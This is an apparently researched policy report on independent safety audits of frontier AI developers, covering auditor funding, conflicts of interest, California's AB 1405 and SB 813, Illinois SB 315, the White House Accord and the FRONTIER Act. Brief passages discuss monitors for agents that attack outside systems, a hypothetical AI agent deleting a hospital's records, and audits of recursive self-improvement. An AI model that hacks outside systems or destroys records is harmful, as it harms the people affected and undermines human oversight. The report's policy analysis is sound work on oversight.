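An accountant may not understand every part of the audit. She can recheck 40 approvals, but she cannot easily tell whether a biologist chose the right questions about viruses. She could pay a second biologist to repeat some of the tests and include any disagreement between the two in the report.

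Accounting firms know how to plan large audits and keep files that another auditor can follow. But in the EU's platform audits they mostly avoided judging whether a company had dealt with its biggest risks. For frontier developers, a technical organisation should probably lead the audit and an accounting firm should handle the records, although few technical organisations have run anything so large.

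The specialists need to be independent too. Irregular supplied the test environments from which Anthropic's models attacked real companies, so it could not credibly audit how well Anthropic isolates those environments.

### Who pays and who chooses

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Whom the auditor has a reason to please | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, to be rehired | Lenient reports |
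| All developers, through a levy | A central fund or the state | Whoever assigns the work | Less competition on quality, and developers may influence the fund |
| Donors | The donors and the developer together | Donors for money, the developer for access | Unpredictable funding |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, by predicting its losses | Little interest in losses above the policy limit |
| Taxpayers | The state | Officials and politicians | Budgets and priorities change with governments |

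Accounting normally uses the first arrangement. Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The Gujarat trial and the record of the credit rating agencies suggest she is right to worry.

An auditor that takes no fee from developers can still depend on them for access. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR doesn't need the companies' money, but it cannot study their unreleased models without their permission. An auditor with a legal right of access, or a fixed term that the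 developer cannot cut short, would have less reason to hold back criticism.

The most detailed alternative is a shared fund, proposed by Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading developer would pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. They calculated that each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, which is similar to what large American companies pay for their financial audits. This would more than cover the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the two highest assurance levels.

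Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, provide the fund's initial money. That could get the fund started quickly, but a developer that disliked an assessor could threaten to stop contributing. A legally required levy would remove that threat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money, and Anthropic has endorsed the general idea.

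The plan is modeled on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and killed a worker, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had a strong reason to want strict inspectors, because a missed defect could destroy their own factories. AI developers have a weaker reason, since outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

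Philanthropic funding has let groups such as METR refuse money from AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. Donors also have their own views about which dangers matter, so an auditor who relies on donors worried about AI takeover may look less closely at other harms, such as discrimination.

Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible audit. An insurer wants the audit to be accurate because it loses money if the auditor is wrong, but its losses are limited to what the policy covers. If a policy pays at most $500 million, a pandemic that cost $500 billion would cost the insurer no more than a $500 million accident. Koivula and Tlaie accept that global risks make insurance difficult, and say that it would have to be combined with strong liability laws.

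### Shares, large clients and new jobs

Many people with the right skills have worked for AI developers and own shares they cannot yet sell. If an auditor has $3 million of a developer's shares and a critical report would lower their value by 10%, publishing it would cost her $300,000. Sending her to audit a competitor might not help, because she could then gain from being too harsh. She would have to sell the shares first or stay out of audits of any company whose results affect their price.

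An auditing firm can also depend too much on one customer, which is hard to avoid when there are so few frontier developers. Even a firm that audited five of them for equal fees would get 20% of its audit income from each. Koivula and Tlaie propose making assessors change companies after a set period, as the auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. This would limit the dependence, but new assessors would be less familiar with the developer's systems.

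Auditors may also hope for a job at the company they are examining. A ban on joining a developer soon after auditing it would help, but developers often pay very well, and some specialists might refuse to become auditors if that ruled out working for one. A one-year wait seems a fair compromise, particularly if the auditing firm pays part of the person's salary during that year.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

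The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, AVERI's Miles Brundage and Fathom's Andrew Freedman all signed the September letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

- Evaluators should control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no owner, payment terms or other business that would compromise their independence.
- Each developer should host several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
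- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should also be able to speak to the board directly, without managers filtering what they say.
- Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

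These conditions still allow a developer to choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. The fourth condition would partly make up for this by keeping funding in place after a critical report, though the letter doesn't specify where the money should come from. Some signatories run organisations that would gain work if developers adopted the conditions, but that is not a good reason to reject them.

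The signatories want governments or industry bodies to make such conditions standard and enforce them. They point to AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for credible evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early, and METR's Frontier Risk Report is one of the first examples of its use. AEF-1 covers the relationship between evaluator and developer, so it could complement the criteria an auditor uses to judge the developer. Before relying on an evaluation, a customer could ask whether it followed AEF-1.

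### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

California has gone furthest in regulating the auditors themselves. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

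A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so someone who audits whether OpenAI follows its framework would probably have to register. Someone who only measures a model's hacking ability probably would not. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the definition in an earlier draft of the companion law also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

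According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, auditors register by paying a fee and submitting a description of their services, their professional certificates and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must report important changes within 90 days and keep their audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The public can report misconduct to the agency. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

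Auditors may not examine their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial, business or personal tie would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had important responsibility at the developer for what is being audited. An engineer who left OpenAI's monitoring team in January could not audit the monitors in June, though she might be able to audit something else at the company.

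The legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. Earlier drafts banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, according to the legislature's summary, bans them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply to the developer as soon as their work on it ends.

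Each audit report must state its scope, results and limitations, suggest how to fix any deficiencies, and indicate whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must sign and date a statement that she followed the law. The law also protects whistleblowers who work for auditors.

Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the board, which must investigate. This avoids duplicate rules, but the board may need to hire people who understand AI before it can judge whether an accountant tested a model carelessly.

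Registration does not prove that an auditor is competent. A customer can learn from the register who the auditor is and what certificates she has, but not whether she would notice a broken filter.

### SB 813, recognised verifiers and lawsuits

The other law, SB 813, deals with auditors' competence. It creates a voluntary status, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish the application requirements and approval criteria by 1 January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

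An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions free from the developer's control. The criteria don't specify how many experts are enough, so their effect depends heavily on the details the agency adds. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and revise the criteria regularly as technology changes.

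The law lets the developer pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. A developer could not promise a bonus for a clean report, but it could decline to hire the same IVO again after an unfavorable one.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and must consider grounds such as false statements in audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and weak cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and dangerous details from the report, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

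SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The main incentive for developers to be audited is the effect an audit has in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

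The legislature had considered a stronger incentive. Under an early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a recognised private body had certified the model at the time of the injury. A hospital suing over records deleted by an AI agent, for example, would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Under the final law, the developer can show the audit to the court, which weighs it with the other evidence.

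The final rule seems better while audits are still unproven. A presumption of care would have rewarded developers for getting a certificate from the most lenient verifier they could find. The weaker rule may attract fewer developers, though, and the law firm on Mondaq finds its meaning unclear. An audit might even harm a developer's defence. If the auditor had warned in March that the agent could delete records, and the developer had ignored her, the hospital's lawyers could try to use her report as evidence against the developer.

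### The executive order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the requirements for IVOs. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on changing state law, for example to require outside evaluators at AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

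The agency published its recommendations in November, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the four, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, and Stanford professor Rob Reich, who signed the Evaluator Forum's letter.

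Under the proposals, the largest developers could no longer opt out. The state would set minimum standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, assess the developers continually and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning IVOs to developers itself, which would deal with the biggest gap in SB 813.

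According to Wiblin, developers would have to prove that they comply, and a court could stop a developer that failed to do so from developing its models further. This would make an auditor's position much stronger. If a company had deleted the records she needed, she would not have to prove that they contained anything bad.

The report suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. This could give developers another reason to ask for less thorough audits. If a thorough audit costs $5 million and a basic one $1 million, a 10% surcharge would add $500,000 to the thorough audit but only $100,000 to the basic one. A charge based on a developer's size would raise the money without this problem.

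The recommendations need legislation, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that independent verification is one of the parts he welcomes. The report covers only catastrophic risks, but its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

### Training, licensing and inspecting auditors

Short courses seem to have helped factory auditors. In similar courses, engineers could learn how to sample evidence and write findings that another auditor can check, and accountants could learn how models, filters and training runs work. Both would benefit from some months of supervised work on a real audit before leading one.

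Accreditation means that a recognised body checks auditors' competence before they start work. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to show a record of successful red-teaming and strong security of their own. Those requirements make sense, but in a new field they could leave the work to a handful of established groups. A practical exam would be fairer to newcomers. The accrediting body could build a mock AI company with 30 faults hidden in its logs, filters and test networks, then count the faults the applicant finds and the false alarms it raises.

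Auditors also need a reason to stay careful after they get a licence. The law could give them one by letting people who relied on a negligent audit sue the auditor. But if the auditor were liable for the full cost of a catastrophe, no small nonprofit could afford the risk and no insurer would cover it. A reasonable compromise would limit damages for honest mistakes to a multiple of the audit fee, with no limit for fraud.

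Fines from a regulator can be too small to matter. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If only three organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, a regulator will likewise hesitate to close one. The regulator therefore also needs penalties short of closure, such as making the firm repeat an audit at its own expense or banning the individual who signed it.

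Careful auditors need legal protection too. Suppose an auditor reports that a filter fails, and the developer sues her for revealing a trade secret. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions. Under one, a court would dismiss the claim if she had followed the agreed redaction process. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

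A body like the PCAOB would inspect the auditors' work. Its staff would open an audit file, check whether the evidence supports each conclusion, and repeat some of the tests. With so few frontier developers, they could inspect every audit instead of a sample. California has parts of this system, including a requirement to keep documents for ten years and the power to investigate complaints. But an inspector who waits for complaints may never hear about a lenient audit, because the developer is happy with it and nobody else has seen the file.

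Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality. This would cost less than an inspectorate and could start at once, though outsiders would not see the confidential evidence. Sharing results would work best for tests of public models, because another evaluator can repeat those tests.

### Private verifiers or public auditors?

Freedman hopes that licensed private verifiers would "insulate the facts" from political choices, and they could usually pay specialists more than a government does. Scholl doubts that facts stay out of politics so easily. He points out that people still fight politically over vaccines despite the evidence that they are safe. His main objection is that developers will choose lenient verifiers. This applies to SB 813 as it stands, but less to the November proposals, under which the state might choose the verifier and the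 largest developers could not avoid an audit.

He also explains why customers may not demand strict verifiers. Someone who buys a building wants it to survive a fire, so they benefit from strict fire inspections. A business that buys an AI model may prefer a verifier that requires little, because the developer can then spend more on useful features. Freedman's market therefore needs a customer who cares about everyone else, most obviously the state.

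Compulsory audits also have a drawback. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations assessed to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan sees more danger in voluntary tests that developers run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both problems can occur, but a compulsory audit at least gives the auditor access when a developer would rather refuse it.

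There is a good case for government auditors in the most sensitive work. To test whether a model could help a hostile state build a weapon, an examiner may need classified information about what that state already knows. A private firm with the test questions and the model's answers would also become a target for spies. Government scientists with security clearances could do this work without sharing the details more widely, and they would not need the developer to hire them again.

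Government examiners would face other pressures. A government may want its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or want to use the models in its own armed forces. Political leaders can also change the examiners' priorities or cut their budget, as happened at the PCAOB. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed a proposal to give an independent state commission authority over frontier AI companies. That independence would help, particularly if the commission's money came from fees rather than from a budget that politicians set each year.

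Public and private auditors could divide the work. A government institute might run the weapons tests and check whether foreign spies could steal the weights, while a licensed private auditor examined everything else. The institute would give the private auditor a signed result without the classified evidence, and she would have to state in her report that she relied on the result and could not check it.

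## Which laws and agreements call for audits?

Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires frontier developers to undergo regular independent safety audits, starting in 2028. The leading American developers have also promised outside audits in a one-page, unenforceable agreement with the White House. Congress is considering a bill that would go further than either.

### The White House Accord

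On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies committed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full.

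The innermost layer is internal controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. For example, a company that promises to stop, within ten minutes, any agent that attacks an outside system would need a monitor to detect the attack and someone on call to respond.

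Next, an internal team ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The team might stage a fake attack and find the staff took 40 minutes to respond. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. She could repeat the drill on another date and check whether the internal team had reported its bad result. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure managers act on them. If the response still took 40 minutes, the directors could set a deadline for improving it.

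The outside auditor assesses whether controls work, which is also part of a Type 2 examination. But the companies did not agree on how often to hold audits or what period each should cover. National Law Review points out that the accord also sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may write the criteria for their own audits. Since the auditor checks only whether controls work "as intended", a company that kept missing its ten-minute target could change the target to an hour.

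A company can also choose an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. OpenAI links its November agreements with four assessors to the accord, but none of the four has agreed to sign an opinion on whether OpenAI's controls worked throughout a period. Avani Desai sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her company sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter rules, but the accord does not answer her question.

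The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is legally voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit could still face a deception case under ordinary consumer law, as Facebook did over privacy. The signatories suggest that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

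### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The Illinois law applies to "large frontier developers", which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes as companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train.

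Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Illinois law requires an independent third party to audit a covered AI developer's compliance once a year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the audit will probably consist of checking whether the developer followed its own framework, which may be weak but must address every required topic. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access, the contents of the audit report, how long the developer must keep the report and what the developer must publish (LegiScan,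 *IL SB0315*, 2026).

A company that breaks the law can be fined, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls enforcement in the three states nearly identical. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, and a published report of serious failures might cost it more in lost business.

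The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, but developers will keep improving their models in the meantime. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold between Pritzker's signature and the start of the audit requirement.

### New York, California and the European Union

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires an annual third-party audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Both states require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor to check what they publish. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

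The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train poses this risk. These companies must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the New York and California laws because all of them mostly require companies to assess and disclose their own risk management.

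The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes a little further. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often while evaluators are scarce.

Even without these exceptions, the code would not require a periodic audit. The outside evaluator assesses a particular model, usually before its release, and does not check whether the company's controls worked over the following months. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they followed it, but they may do this themselves. The European Commission's AI Office has some of an auditor's powers, since it can examine a model or appoint independent experts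 to do so, but it has no regular schedule for these examinations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could use their combined economic power to persuade developers to accept such rules. Matt O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has its own.

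### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would require large frontier developers to have an annual compliance audit. Very large ones would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

The federal bill counts a company as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, over the previous three years, had total revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would therefore cover a start-up that trained such a model, had revenue of $40 million a year and spent $2 billion over the three years, though its revenue is too low for the Illinois law. But a company that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research could fall below both revenue thresholds,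 however much it spent. The Commerce Department official in charge could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so companies might fall below them as training gets cheaper.

In the annual audit, a third party would check whether the company had "substantially complied" with its published framework. The framework, unlike today's voluntary ones, would have to meet minimum federal requirements, which the official would review every year. The auditor would describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, explain the audit methods and sign the results.

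The auditor would need experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither she nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and her fee could not depend on the result. She would get access to all the records, systems and staff she reasonably needed. The company could make her read documents on its premises and stop her from taking notes or making copies. These restrictions would protect secrets, but a regulator who later wanted to check her work might find little evidence in her files.

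Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each redaction. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that missed its audit deadline by 100 days could owe up to $100 million.

In an accounting magazine, Jim Germer calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late if companies do not keep records as events happen (Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*). The bill's section on annual audits requires the company to keep the auditor's report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but sets no such period for the logs and messages on which the auditor's conclusions depend.

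### Licensed verifiers

The bill's stricter examination would apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization. The verifier would report at least every six months, and its work would cover the company's internal use of its models. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not demand changes before officials saw it.

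Unlike the annual auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $300 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The standard also allows more danger from more useful models, even if the people in danger receive few of the benefits.

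Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This should discourage lenient reports, but it might also encourage verifiers to recommend many minor fixes so that they can cite one after an accident.

The company would still choose its verifier. To get a licence, the verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, though its fees could come from that industry. The Commerce Department would have to resolve this conflict in its rules on funding. The requirement to hire a verifier would start within a year after the department licensed the first one able to do the work, so a shortage of qualified applicants could delay it indefinitely.

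The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

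OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

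Trahan's other main change concerns state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in third-party auditing, which could override the Illinois audits. In a summary published on 19 November, she proposed letting state laws survive if they protect people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. Someone would have to decide which law protects people more. Illinois, for example, covers some companies that spend too little on AI to fall under the federal bill, but the bill's verifiers would examine the biggest developers more thoroughly.

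Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

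| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Only if Congress passes it | Only if Congress passes it | The Act is, but companies choose whether to sign the code |
| Covered firms | Six signatories | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Providers of models with systemic risk |
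| Frequency | Not set | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with reports at least every six months | Mostly for each new model |
| Criteria | Controls work as the company intends | Compliance with the company's obligations | The company's framework, which must meet federal minimums | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Named dangers, with limits the company sets |
| Auditor independence | "Independent", but undefined | Independent third party | No financial interest, no fee that depends on the result | Federal licence and independence from the industry | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
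| Publication | Not required | Required, under rules in the law | Summary and redacted report | Reports go to the government and the company | Reports go to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Sanctions | None | Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day | A careless verifier can lose its licence | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |

### Should the law require audits?

Supporters of a legal requirement argue that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. If one developer delays a release for two months to fix problems its auditor found, a rival without an auditor can take its customers. A law would impose the same checks on both. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that developers probably won't take strong enough measures unless governments step in. Developers can also reinterpret their own promises, as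 critics accuse OpenAI of doing with embedded evaluators.

Compulsory audits could entrench the leading companies. A paper that Miranda Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that keep new competitors out, and of capture, an industry's control over those who oversee it (Broadband Breakfast). The fees alone are unlikely to keep anyone out. A company at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold would pay perhaps $3 million for three annual AAL-2 audits, or 0.3% of the $1 billion it had spent on AI. Capture is a more serious danger, because the leading developers employ many of the people who know enough to write the criteria.

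Some lawmakers want the government to review AI models itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under a bill he introduced in November with a Republican colleague, the National Security Agency would have 30 days, and sometimes 60, to examine a powerful model before release. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The agency would not check months later whether the company still followed its safety procedures, such as having staff read alerts, so its review could not replace a periodic audit.

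Trump prefers to rely on the companies. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said after the accord, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. A better argument for keeping audits voluntary is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. Apollo and METR are still working out their methods, and a law passed now could commit auditors to outdated tests. Companies may also show more to an evaluator they trust than to one the law forces on them.

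Lawmakers can require an audit without prescribing the tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law and licensing verifiers to assess each company's framework (King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. The accord's signatories do not have to publish anything, so if one quietly stopped its audits, the public might not find out.

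Opponents of state mandates also complain about conflicting rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers. Satisfying several states' auditors would still be wasteful, and a federal law could reduce the duplication by letting one audit count in every state.

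Others would leave it to customers and insurers to demand audits, which Brundage thinks they might do even without a law. Companies commonly get SOC 2 reports because their business customers ask for them, which is good evidence for this approach. Each customer or insurer could ask for as much checking as its own risk justified, without waiting for a legislature to agree on a standard.

As Scholl argues about private verifiers, customers have little reason to pay for protection against disasters that would mostly harm other people. Governments have more reason to insist on audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that even the original FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for what they buy. A state could therefore refuse to buy from developers without a recent audit, though it would have less influence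 over a developer that used its most dangerous model only internally and sold nothing.
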